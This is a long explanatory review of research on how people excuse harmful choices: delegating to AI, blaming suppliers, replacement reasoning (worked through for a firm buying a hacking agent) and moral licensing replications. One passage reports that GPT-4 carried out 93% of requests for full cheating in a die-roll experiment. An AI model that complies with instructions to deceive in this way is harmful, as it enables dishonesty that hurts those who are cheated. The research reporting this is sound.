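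AI gives people a new way to shift responsibility, because they can ask for a result without saying how to get it. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, the researchers report 13 experiments on this. In one of them, 597 Americans saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

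- **Rules:** they specified what number to report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** they chose which set of past reports the program would learn from, and could see that some sets were dishonest.
- **A goal:** they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated using rules, 50% using examples and 15% using the dial. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

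The dial exaggerates the contrast a little. Köbis and colleagues counted only one of its seven positions as honest, so people who set it at random would be honest about 14% of the time, close to the actual figure. But random settings can't explain the whole result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, whereas only about 17% would have done so if they had chosen at random among the six dishonest positions.

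The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine receives them. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and they asked for about as much from human helpers as from AI. In a tax version, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants intended an AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The helpers differed much more in whether they complied. In the die-roll task, OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating, while human helpers carried out 42%, even though the humans earned a bonus for following instructions. The models in these experiments are now old, so current systems may behave differently.

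A security lead could tell an AI agent to "find as many weaknesses as possible", later learn that it had broken into a supplier's network, and truthfully say that nobody told it to. To prevent this, the lead should first write down what the goal would allow as an explicit rule, such as "Enter a supplier's network if that reveals more holes." If they wouldn't sign the rule, they should forbid the action. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions.

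#### Judging oneself and others

People may also be quicker to share blame with an AI when they have done wrong themselves. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone named Riley had consulted Delphi, an AI that gives moral verdicts, and had then kept $8 of $10 and given a stranger $2. Participants rated how good or bad that person should feel and how much praise or blame that person deserved, on scales from −50 to 50.

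Participants judged themselves more leniently than Riley only when Delphi had labelled the split ethical, which gave them a justification. In that case they gave themselves an average of −11.6 and Riley −20.8. When Delphi had labelled the split unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2) than Riley (−12.9). In another experiment, about a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, participants judged themselves slightly more leniently than another owner. They also rated the car as slightly more aware of its surroundings when they imagined owning it.

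These results are weaker evidence than the die-roll experiments. Participants only imagined the wrongdoing and had no money at stake, and some of the statistical tests seem to treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Still, the first result shows why it helps to imagine someone else giving the excuse, because "The AI said it was fine" sounded better to participants when the choice was their own.

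Other people accept the excuse to some extent. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had participants choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some first read advice from an AI or a human. Another 633 Americans learned what these participants had done and could give up some of their own points to take points away from them.

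| Selfish choice made after | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 |

Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI (4.33) or a human (4.35), so "the AI recommended it" was as effective an excuse as "my consultant recommended it". Evaluators held people who followed selfish AI advice slightly more responsible than those who followed selfish human advice, but didn't punish them more.

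The result for generous advice suggests that people have a reason not to ask a chatbot whether the purchase is ethical. A lead who asks, gets a warning and buys the agent anyway may face more blame than one who never asked.

### Blaming suppliers and customers

AI products usually pass through many companies, so there is nearly always someone else to hold responsible. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that dealing with it was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

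One engineer compared their work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer had then used for gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another engineer, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, declined full responsibility for the components because other people had written them, and placed final responsibility on the client who would deploy a translation service. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, because it let the engineers "turn a blind eye" to some social questions.

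Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer's remarks sounded like statements of fact, not attempts to escape blame. They trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity makes software easier to build, but it also makes ignoring what happens elsewhere feel like good engineering. The justification is therefore hard to classify as motivated. Employers and employees both benefit from it, but an engineer with nothing to gain might pick it up just by learning the job.

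When everyone reasons like this, they create what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame the others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers a better standard, dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. The organisation using the AI remains mainly responsible, but suppliers answer for the risks they shape.

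The security lead can use the standard to test the excuse "The vendor decides who gets a copy." The vendor controls sales to other customers and may be the only one that can disable a stolen copy. The lead decides where the firm keeps its own copy, which employees can log in, and whether to pay this vendor at all. So the excuse is fair if a copy is stolen from another customer, but weak if it is stolen from the lead's own firm. Blaming the vendor also does not reduce the harm that the purchase adds.

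Remembering a past case can help in applying the test of the disliked person here. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares two companies that disclaimed responsibility for working conditions at a subcontractor. Nike at first did this with the sweatshops that made its shoes, and OpenAI did it with the poorly paid workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT. Someone who rejected Nike's excuse would need a reason to accept OpenAI's, or to make the same excuse about their own suppliers.

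### Professionals who know the harm best

The flying habits of climate researchers suggest that understanding a harm in detail has a limited effect on whether people excuse their own part in it. Flying resembles many uses of AI in that the traveller benefits while the emissions slightly harm a very large number of people. *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of more than 1,400 academics. Those who studied climate change took about five flights a year for work, compared with four for other researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Climate scientists ‘fly more than other researchers’*.

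The extra flight isn't good evidence of hypocrisy. Climate research often requires fieldwork abroad, and the climate researchers were more likely than their colleagues to offset their flights or travel another way. In all, 29% had skipped a work event because of the carbon footprint of getting there. The climate researchers might have flown even more if they had known less about climate change. The averages can't show how many of the flights were necessary, or how the travellers justified the rest to themselves.

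Lorraine Whitmarsh, who led the study, concludes in Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* that "knowledge alone is not enough". A follow-up experiment with more than 350 researchers found that information about the effects of flying, together with support for workplace policies, made them intend to fly less. Intentions are easier to change than travel, so the experiment doesn't show how many flights these measures would prevent. CAST, the research centre Whitmarsh directed, partly attributes the problem to the professional demands on researchers and to an academic culture that does too little to change them.

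A similar pattern among AI professionals would be unsurprising. Engineers who worry about AI and still build it may be sincere, but their decision to continue is weak evidence that the risk is small. The lead who reasons that hacking agents must be acceptable because other security experts buy them is also relying on weak evidence. Those experts may have judged the harm correctly, or they may have accepted the same convenient reasons.

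## Testing the claim that someone else would do it anyway

A security lead may accept the estimate of 500,000 euros of harm a year and still say that declining the hacking agent would change nothing, because criminals would steal one from another firm. Unlike most of the other justifications, this replacement argument rests on a prediction that can be right or wrong, so the lead should quantify that prediction.

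That number is the replacement rate, r, the share of the harm that would happen even if this decision-maker declined. At r = 0, declining prevents all the harm, and at r = 1 it prevents none. The purchase therefore adds 500,000 × (1 − r) euros of harm a year, and its net value is:

net value = 200,000 − 500,000 × (1 − r)

| Replacement rate (r) | Harm the purchase adds, euros | Net value, euros |
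|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | −300,000 |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | −50,000 |
| 0.6 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 175,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.9 | 50,000 | 150,000 |

The purchase breaks even at r = 0.6. If a lead wants the agent and would honestly estimate r at 0.5, a drift to 0.65 is enough to change the calculated result from a net harm to a net gain. In conversation, those estimates would be "about half" and "about two thirds", and the lead could probably make a decent case for either.

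The break-even rate is 1 minus the ratio of the saving to the harm, so it rises with the harm. If the expected loss per person were 0.50 euros instead of 0.05, the total harm would be 5 million euros and r would have to exceed 0.96. The claim that someone else would probably do it would then be too weak to justify the purchase.

### Who would take the lead's place

The two thousand firms that already own the agent cause their own harm whether or not the lead buys, so their number doesn't by itself show that r is high. They replace the lead's share only if something changes because the lead declined. For example, a criminal who would have stolen this firm's copy might steal another firm's instead. A vendor can copy software for almost nothing, so turning down a licence doesn't free it for another buyer. But if an engineer turns down a job building the agent, the vendor will look for someone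 else to fill the post.

The two parts of the harm need separate estimates. Theft accounts for 400,000 of the 500,000 euros and the vendor's future versions for the other 100,000, so the overall r is 0.8 times the rate for theft plus 0.2 times the rate for future versions. If investors have already paid for the next versions, the rate for future versions is 1, and the purchase breaks even when the rate for theft is 0.5. But this is Budolfson's point about buffers, so a lead who has already removed the 100,000 euros for that reason can't count it again through r.

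The rate for theft depends mostly on substitutes. If criminals can download a free agent that works equally well, stealing this one gives them little, and r is high. If they would have to wait six months for an equally good agent, declining delays the harm by six months, and r for the year is about 0.5. The lead can ask people who investigate break-ins which tools criminals already use and how these compare with the vendor's agent.

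Replacement can also happen through prices. When one buyer withdraws, the price may fall slightly and lead others to buy more. In a textbook competitive market, r = d ÷ (s + d), where d is the percentage by which other buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%, and s is the percentage by which sellers cut their output. If d is 1 and s is 2, r is one third. If sellers can't change their output, s is 0 and r is 1. So when a data centre has sold all its capacity, any share one customer gives up goes to another, at least until the operator decides how much to build next. When a software vendor will sell any number of copies at its list price, r through this channel is near 0.

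#### Rates below 0 and above 1

Rivals may copy the security lead's decision. Suppose there is a one in five chance that this purchase prompts a similar firm to buy an agent it would not otherwise have bought. On average, the purchase then adds 1.2 times its own harm, so r is −0.2 and the net value is −400,000 euros. A decision not to buy can spread in the same way, particularly if the lead explains it to other security leads.

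The rate exceeds 1 if the replacement would do more harm than the person who declined. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) recall that Boris Johnson, then a British cabinet minister, used this argument in 2016 against suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He said other Western countries would fill the gap with fewer scruples. Some AI employees argue similarly that their company must stay in the race. Falk and colleagues accept that such side effects can exist but suspect that people often cite them merely as an excuse. The argument has little force for the security lead, because the vendor can sell to a careless firm and a careful one at the same time.

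Companies may also understate their own effect. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) gives an example from the American opioid crisis. A spokeswoman for McKesson, the largest distributor of opioids from 2006 to 2012, denied that the company had influenced how much people consumed. Yet research found that Purdue Pharma's marketing of the painkiller OxyContin increased sales and overdose deaths. Ziegler and colleagues doubt that Purdue's dissolution will end the crisis now that others can take its place. A company that creates a market may therefore have a low r at the start and a high one after competitors arrive.

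#### Jobs and benefits

Comparing oneself with the next candidate for a job is too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, describes a chain in which each replacement leaves a gap that somebody else may fill. If an engineer declines to build the hacking agent, the person who takes the job may leave a team that writes defensive software, and that team then has to hire too. The effect of declining is the sum of the changes along the chain. Few people can trace more than a step or two, which is a reason to use a wide range for r.

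The same rate should apply to benefits that someone else would provide. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014) considers whether people should take lucrative but morally controversial jobs and give the money away. In a reply published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the writer observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but feel they share responsibility for the harm. That feeling can change the answer. Suppose an engineer's work on the agent would bring customers 300,000 euros of benefit and cause 400,000 euros of harm, and a replacement would do 90% of it. Discounting only the harm by 90% gives a net gain of 260,000 euros, while discounting both gives a net loss of 10,000. The security lead's saving needs no such adjustment, because no other firm's purchase would save this firm money.

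### Experiments on being pivotal

A person is pivotal when their own choice decides the outcome. Falk and colleagues tested whether people behave worse when they can believe that they are not. They recruited 252 participants in Bonn, mostly students, and 124 of them decided alone whether to save a mouse and earn nothing or have it gassed and earn 10 euros. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Every person who chose killing earned 10 euros, but all eight mice died if even one person did so. Alone, 46.0% chose killing, compared with 58.6% in groups. Every group contained at least one such person, so all the groups' mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

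Falk and colleagues' model of these choices is similar to the lead's calculation. In the model, someone who cares about consequences multiplies the moral cost of the deaths by their chance of being pivotal, and takes the money if the result is less than 10 euros. The chance of being pivotal corresponds to 1 − r. As the model predicts, participants who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more willing to kill. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant valued avoiding eight deaths at about 71 euros, yet the groups accepted eight deaths for 10 euros per participant.

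They then repeated the experiment with 481 participants and a charity for children with cancer. People could keep 10 euros or donate 15. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of 120 euros, 58.3% did. Participants then learned what had happened to the donation and chose again. The selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. In a version where people chose in turn, 153 participants knew that somebody had already destroyed the donation, and only eight of them gave up the money.

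The replacement argument was almost entirely correct for each person in these groups who kept the money. With 41.7% of people choosing to donate, the chance that all seven others would donate was about 0.2% (0.417 to the seventh power). But the eight together could have saved the donation, so r for the group as a whole was 0. Because r depends on who is deciding, a lead who can coordinate with other buyers should calculate it for all of them together as well as for one firm.

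#### Markets where anyone can step in

Ziegler and colleagues studied the argument in markets of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned its two parties some money and cancelled a donation of 1.50 euros to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth 3.80 euros for buyer and seller to divide, and the last only 0.20 euros. The experimenters varied how much each person could trade:

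| Limit per trader | Trades made, as a share of the maximum | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One unit in a market of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units in a market of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| Fifteen units in a market of 15 | 99% | 83% |

With the tighter limits, a trader who held back reduced the number of trades that could take place. In the unrestricted market, anyone could serve the whole market, so holding back only left the profit to somebody else. Only 9% of the participants in the unrestricted market would cancel a donation for 20 cents when deciding alone. Across all three markets, participants rated cancelling a donation for 1 euro as, at best, "somewhat socially inappropriate" on average. This norm was about as strong in the unrestricted market as in the other two, but almost nobody there followed it.

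To test whether a few ruthless traders had produced this result by making all the trades that others declined, the experimenters formed groups whose members all had moderate scruples. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. The experimenters also showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people were active, and others figures from a session in which nobody was. Those who saw the inactive session expected about four fewer of the nine others to trade. Among traders who moved first, those who saw the inactive session were 26 percentage points less likely to try to trade. This is better evidence than the correlation in the mouse experiment, because the experimenters controlled what people believed about their replacements.

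#### Two excuses for the same flight

In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary paper, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the argument on ordinary purchases in a survey experiment with 2,414 Germans. One choice was between an 85-euro flight from Munich to Paris, which emitted 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a 110-euro train journey, which emitted 24. The others were between imported and German apples and between standard and organic cotton shirts. The experimenters carried out one choice for a random fifth of the participants. Those who had picked the cheaper option received the price difference in cash. For those who had picked the greener one, a donation cut emissions by the difference between the two products.

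Some participants read a replacement excuse, such as that someone else might take the flight if they didn't. Others read a waste excuse, such as that the seat might stay empty. The table shows how much each excuse raised the share of participants choosing the high-emission option, compared with those who read neither.

| Product | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 5.5 points | 12.1 points |
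| Standard shirt | 5.4 points (weak evidence) | 11.5 points |
| Imported apples | No clear effect | 7.9 points |

The researchers measured moral costs by raising the price gap until people gave up the greener option. The waste excuse lowered this switching point for all three products, by roughly 5 euros for the flight. The replacement excuse lowered it by about 3 euros for the flight, though the evidence for this was weak, and had no clear effect on the other two products.

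One excuse assumes that another person will take the seat, and the other assumes that nobody will. The real donation depended only on the participant, so its replacement rate, r, was 0, yet a sentence about strangers still changed what people chose. Some participants may have answered as if the story were real, but the result suggests that the excuse can affect choices without anyone estimating r.

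Practitioners can apply the waste excuse to AI by saying that the vendor has already trained the model or that their firm has already paid for the licence. As Danzer and Holzmann point out, both excuses leave out that lower demand can reduce harm in the long run. What the vendor says about whether its next version depends on new contracts matters here too, and a lead whose firm already holds a licence can ask whether to renew it.

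### Why the experiments disagree about norms

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports a series of experiments on the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" and concludes that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting its effect. A 2017 working paper with the same title made a firmer claim, that participants did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral but were more inclined to act selfishly when no norm existed. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, found a norm that nearly everyone broke.

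The norm against trading in the vaccine markets may have been too mild. Participants rated trading as somewhat inappropriate, and less so in a market than when one person decided alone. Traders in the unrestricted market could also see donations disappear one after another, whereas someone who decides once can still hope that others are behaving well.

Repetition may contribute too. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir argue that repeated play, rather than the market, caused the moral decline in an earlier mouse experiment by Falk and Szech. Ziegler and colleagues checked this by having some people decide alone over the same four periods. The share who had cancelled a donation at least once for an amount no greater than its value rose from 49% in the first period to 59% over all four, while in the one-unit market it rose from 62% to 89%. So repetition had some effect but didn't account for all of the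 decline. It also can't explain the jump from 78.3% to 99% of possible trades, since the markets ran for the same number of periods.

Most plausibly, a norm restrains people while they believe others are following it, and weakens once they see that others are not. The effect also seems to grow as it becomes more certain that someone else would do it anyway. It was about 5 points when another person "might" buy the product, 13 to 19 points in groups of eight, and close to total when participants knew that the donation was already lost. These were different tasks with different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

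### Whether people inflate the replacement rate

These experiments show that people act on the belief that they are replaceable, but provide little evidence that they exaggerate how replaceable they are. In the charity experiment by Falk and colleagues, people who chose first in their group estimated, on average, a 31.3% chance that all the others would donate. Only 2 of the 17 donations (11.8%) that survived the first choice survived the rest, so the first choosers overestimated their influence and their r was too low. Another 87 people, who were not involved in the experiment, read the instructions and estimated the same kind of chance for groups choosing simultaneously. They were rewarded for accuracy, and their average estimate was close to that of the participants. Ziegler and colleagues also found no significant difference between traders and uninvolved spectators.

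Danzer and Holzmann found that both excuses made participants think more people chose the flight, even though the waste excuse implied that others were staying away from it. They suggest that participants may have distorted their beliefs to make choosing the flight feel acceptable.

The security lead has more freedom to reach a convenient answer than the students had, because r combines guesses about criminals, investors and other firms, and nobody pays the lead for accuracy. As with the expected loss per person, a colleague with no stake in the purchase should also write down a range for r. If the colleague says 0.3 to 0.5 and the lead says 0.6 to 0.8, they should compare reasons, starting with which substitutes each had in mind.

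Someone inclined to refuse could make the error Falk and colleagues observed and overestimate what refusing achieves. A penetration tester who says that turning down the agent will keep such tools from criminals assumes that r is near 0, and should explain why criminals couldn't get an equally capable tool elsewhere.

### Taking part in harm that would happen anyway

Many people reject the replacement argument even when r is 1. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in the energy company's fraud. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it", and compared it to an excuse for murder.

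Philosophers call participation in someone else's wrongdoing complicity. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022) describes Tristram McPherson's argument that a person who buys meat cooperates with the industry's wrongful plan, much as someone might cooperate with a racist estate agent's plan. The article adds that the argument works only if the buyer has a reasonable alternative.

The lead does have an alternative, since the specialists are still available. It is less clear that the vendor has a wrongful plan. A vendor that sells hacking agents to anyone who pays, knowing that some buyers are criminals, comes closer to having one than a vendor that checks its customers and occasionally loses a copy to thieves. So the complicity objection gives the lead a reason to care which vendor gets the money, even if declining would not change the total harm.

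A harder problem is whether people can be complicit in a harm that would happen without them. Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021) gives the example of taking a shortcut across a lawn that enough other walkers will ruin anyway. The walker contributes to the damage, but the lawn would look the same if they stayed on the path. The legal philosopher John Gardner begins *Complicity and Causality* (2007) with Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave person may have to let the lie come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner argues that people can take part in another's wrong only by contributing causally to it. A replaceable person can still be a cause, like a soldier in a firing squad whose bullet is one of several that would each have killed the prisoner. On that view, r measures how much difference someone makes, not whether they took part.

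Consequentialists reply that taking part matters only if it changes what happens. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, describes Jonathan Glover's defence of this view, with the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else would otherwise take. Refusing the job may keep the person out of weapons work, but it protects nobody. If the pay would let them do some good, refusing could leave the world slightly worse.

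This reply is sound for a consequentialist when r is 1, but r is rarely 1 outside a laboratory. Substitutes may be worse or slower to arrive, lower demand can reduce later production, and other people may notice a refusal. MacAskill is sympathetic to reasoning from replaceability, but *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (MacAskill, 2017) concludes that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

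Colleagues may accept the argument more readily than they should. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) reports experiments in which participants judged people less responsible for a success if somebody else could easily have replaced them. For a ship that needed one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, the researchers' model gives the tailor more responsibility if the village has fewer spare tailors. The experiments covered only good outcomes, so they don't show whether people discount blame for harm in the same way.

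The lead can decide without settling the philosophical dispute, but should keep the two questions apart. At r = 0.65 the purchase has a net value of 25,000 euros a year. A lead who thinks that taking part is wrong in itself can decide whether avoiding it is worth giving up that amount, without pretending that r is 0.5. Similarly, a scientist who refuses to use a chatbot because of its emissions can give "I don't want to be part of this" as a reason, whatever the value of r. If the scientist also says that refusing reduces emissions, they need an estimate of how much of that electricity someone else would use instead.

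## Checking whether good deeds served as permission

A security lead who has given up the replacement argument may still feel comfortable buying the hacking agent because they have run a careful network for years and their firm gives free security training to small hospitals. Moral licensing means acting less morally because of an earlier good deed. Psychologists once treated it as well established, but many of the experiments have since failed to replicate, so this check should carry less weight than the others. The remaining evidence mostly concerns good deeds that other people can see, so the check is more useful for judging what the lead tells the board than what the lead privately feels.

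### Credits and credentials

*Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* (Ran, Hou and colleagues, 2022) compares two proposed ways in which a good deed could license a bad one. In the first, called moral credits, the good deed earns credit that offsets the bad one, which the person still regards as bad. In the second, called moral credentials, a good record makes a doubtful act look innocent.

A lead relying on credits might think, "This will probably help some criminals, but look what we do for hospitals." That lead could accept the estimate of 500,000 euros of harm a year and still feel entitled to cause it. A lead relying on credentials might think, "We're a careful firm, so nothing we buy can be doing much harm," and would probably doubt the estimate.

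Suppose the hospital training prevents 300,000 euros of losses a year. The hospitals get the training whether or not the firm buys the agent, so the purchase has a net value of −300,000 euros, before any allowance for replacement. A lead who treats good deeds as credits might instead add the training's 300,000 euros to the 200,000 euros that the agent saves and conclude that the total cancels the harm. The training belongs in the sum only if the firm would have to stop it without the agent's savings.

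Credentials are harder to dismiss because a good record can be evidence. Suppose careless firms have a 1 in 10 chance of a break-in each year and careful firms a 1 in 100 chance. A careful firm would then have a 90% chance of going ten years without a break-in, and a careless firm a 35% chance. Ten clean years are therefore about 2.6 times as likely at a careful firm, so the lead can reasonably lower the estimated chance of theft. Lowering it from 1 in 500 to 1 in 800 would cut the expected loss from theft from 400,000 to 250,000 euros. Adding the 100,000 euros for the vendor's future versions brings the total to 350,000 euros, still more than the saving. The hospital training shows generosity, but it is only weak evidence of how well the firm would guard its copy of the agent.

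### The hiring experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) started most of this research with three experiments on Princeton students. In the second, 132 students first chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, with the highest grades and a degree from a prestigious university. For some students this applicant was a White man, and for others a White woman or a Black man.

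The students then considered a second job. Some imagined being the police chief of a small town where officers told racist jokes and a Black patrolman had quit within a year. Others imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with building contractors. Both groups rated whether the job suited one race or sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured a White person or a man. Students whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the others.

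In the first experiment, some students judged statements such as "Most women are not really smart", while others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. Men who judged the "most women" statements then leaned further towards hiring a man for the cement job than the other men did (5.1 against 4.4), but women showed no such effect.

The credentials in these experiments were weak because, as Monin and Miller point out, anyone who wanted to hire well would have picked the star applicant. The lead's record may contain similarly weak credentials, such as having once turned down a tool that no sensible person would have bought.

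Whether the students behaved worse is also debatable. Monin and Miller designed the second job so that there was a respectable reason to prefer a White man, and they describe credentials as making people more comfortable saying what they already think. Some students may have given an honest opinion they would otherwise have kept to themselves. A good record could similarly make a lead more willing to argue for an unpopular but justified purchase.

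### How the evidence weakened

Researchers usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. Here, a positive d means that people behaved less morally after a good deed than people in a comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who did a good deed has a 50% chance of behaving worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group when d is 0, a 59% chance when d is 0.31, and a 73% chance when d is 0.87.

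*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) estimated an effect size of 0.31 from 91 studies with 7,397 participants. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. This is a concern because the average of published results will be too high if researchers and journals mostly publish studies that find an effect.

*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrects for this bias in two ways. The first method checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, then extends the trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error. It gave a d of −0.05, practically zero. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts for the missing results, which gave a d of 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first figure may be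 too low and the second too high.

Repeating the original experiments gave mixed results. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same studies, reproduced Monin and Miller's effect, but the effect size (d) was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original, according to *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). Xiao and colleagues later repeated the second hiring experiment online with 932 people and found no reliable effect. Their study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Chambers (2024), in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, called the result "a resounding non-replication".

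One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, wondered whether choosing a Black applicant is a weaker credential today than it was in 2001. Students then may have felt that they were choosing him despite his race, while people today may feel that they are choosing him because of it. In support, Bahník noted that participants in the new study chose the star applicant more often when that person was Black or female. The idea is hard to test because nobody recorded how the original students saw their choice.

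Another well-known study had found that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, tried to repeat this work with 105 and 150 Dutch students and then 940 Americans online, and found no licensing in any of the three samples. Combining these results with the original ones gave an effect size of d = 0.07. About half the participants had not written about themselves as instructed, but the students who had done so showed no licensing either.

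#### A random sample of the literature

People who replicate studies tend to pick famous or doubtful ones, which may not represent the field. To avoid this, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew at random from about 110 experiments that could run online, as they describe in the presentation *Moral Licensing*. They had 22 doctoral students each repeat one experiment with two and a half times the original number of participants. This left 25 findings to compare with the originals.

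| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (a good deed led to worse behaviour) | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (a good deed led to better behaviour) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. Most of the original studies were too small. A typical one had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and an 11% chance of detecting one as large as the replication found. The project is limited because it left out every experiment that needed people to meet in person.

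### When one good deed leads to another

The replications found consistency more often than licensing. One explanation is that people judge their own character by their past actions, so someone who has given to charity decides they are generous and gives again.

Ferguson and colleagues tried to find out when each pattern occurs. Earlier meta-analyses had included only studies whose researchers expected licensing, which left out much of the evidence for consistency. Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds, a total of 217 effects from 31,242 participants. Licensing appeared reliably only in studies that measured a bad act, such as cheating, and not in studies that measured whether people did less good, for example by giving less to charity. The effect for bad acts was 0.25 (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples).

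The larger effect, −0.44, went the other way. In "foot-in-the-door" studies, researchers make a small request and then a bigger one. When the requests were for help with a good cause, agreeing to the first made people more likely to agree to the second. In one such study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

In their 2016 review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin proposed that people are more consistent when they think about how a good deed connects to their values, and more prone to licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. The lead could therefore ask "What did we care about when we set up the hospital training?" instead of "How much have we done?" This is easy to try, but the evidence for it is not strong. Donnelly and colleagues think the conditions that separate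 the two patterns are poorly understood, and Ferguson and colleagues say that current theories cannot readily explain their results.

Ferguson's results don't rule out licensing by the lead, because buying a harmful agent is a bad act and not merely a failure to do good. The foot-in-the-door studies are more encouraging. A lead who has already agreed to ask vendors how they check their customers may be more willing to buy only from vendors that check them properly.

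### Good deeds with an audience

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer a reason why the results vary so much. They suspected that people relax after a good deed mainly when others know about it, because keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one. In a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, they rated how far other people could see what participants did. They could rate only some of the experiments, which gave these results:

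| Could others see the participant's choices? | Effects | Participants | Average effect (g) | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 means that a random person from the good-deed group has about a 64% chance of behaving worse than a random person from the other group. An effect of −0.01 means the good deed made no difference. So there is little evidence that a lead who privately remembers years of careful work will feel free to buy something harmful.

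The result for observed participants is less secure than it looks from the average alone. It comes from 546 people, and the plausible range after correction runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The researchers calculate that the data were about nine times as probable if the effect existed as if it did not, but one of six checks with different starting assumptions did not support the effect. The experiments with an audience may also differ from the others in other ways, because audiences were not assigned at random.

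Rotella and colleagues think that the move to online research has hidden a real effect, since online participants seldom feel watched. This could explain some of the failures to find the effect in Donnelly's project and the registered report, which both ran online. It explains the two Dutch replications less well, since they took place in a laboratory, although those students may not have felt watched either because they filled in their questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles.

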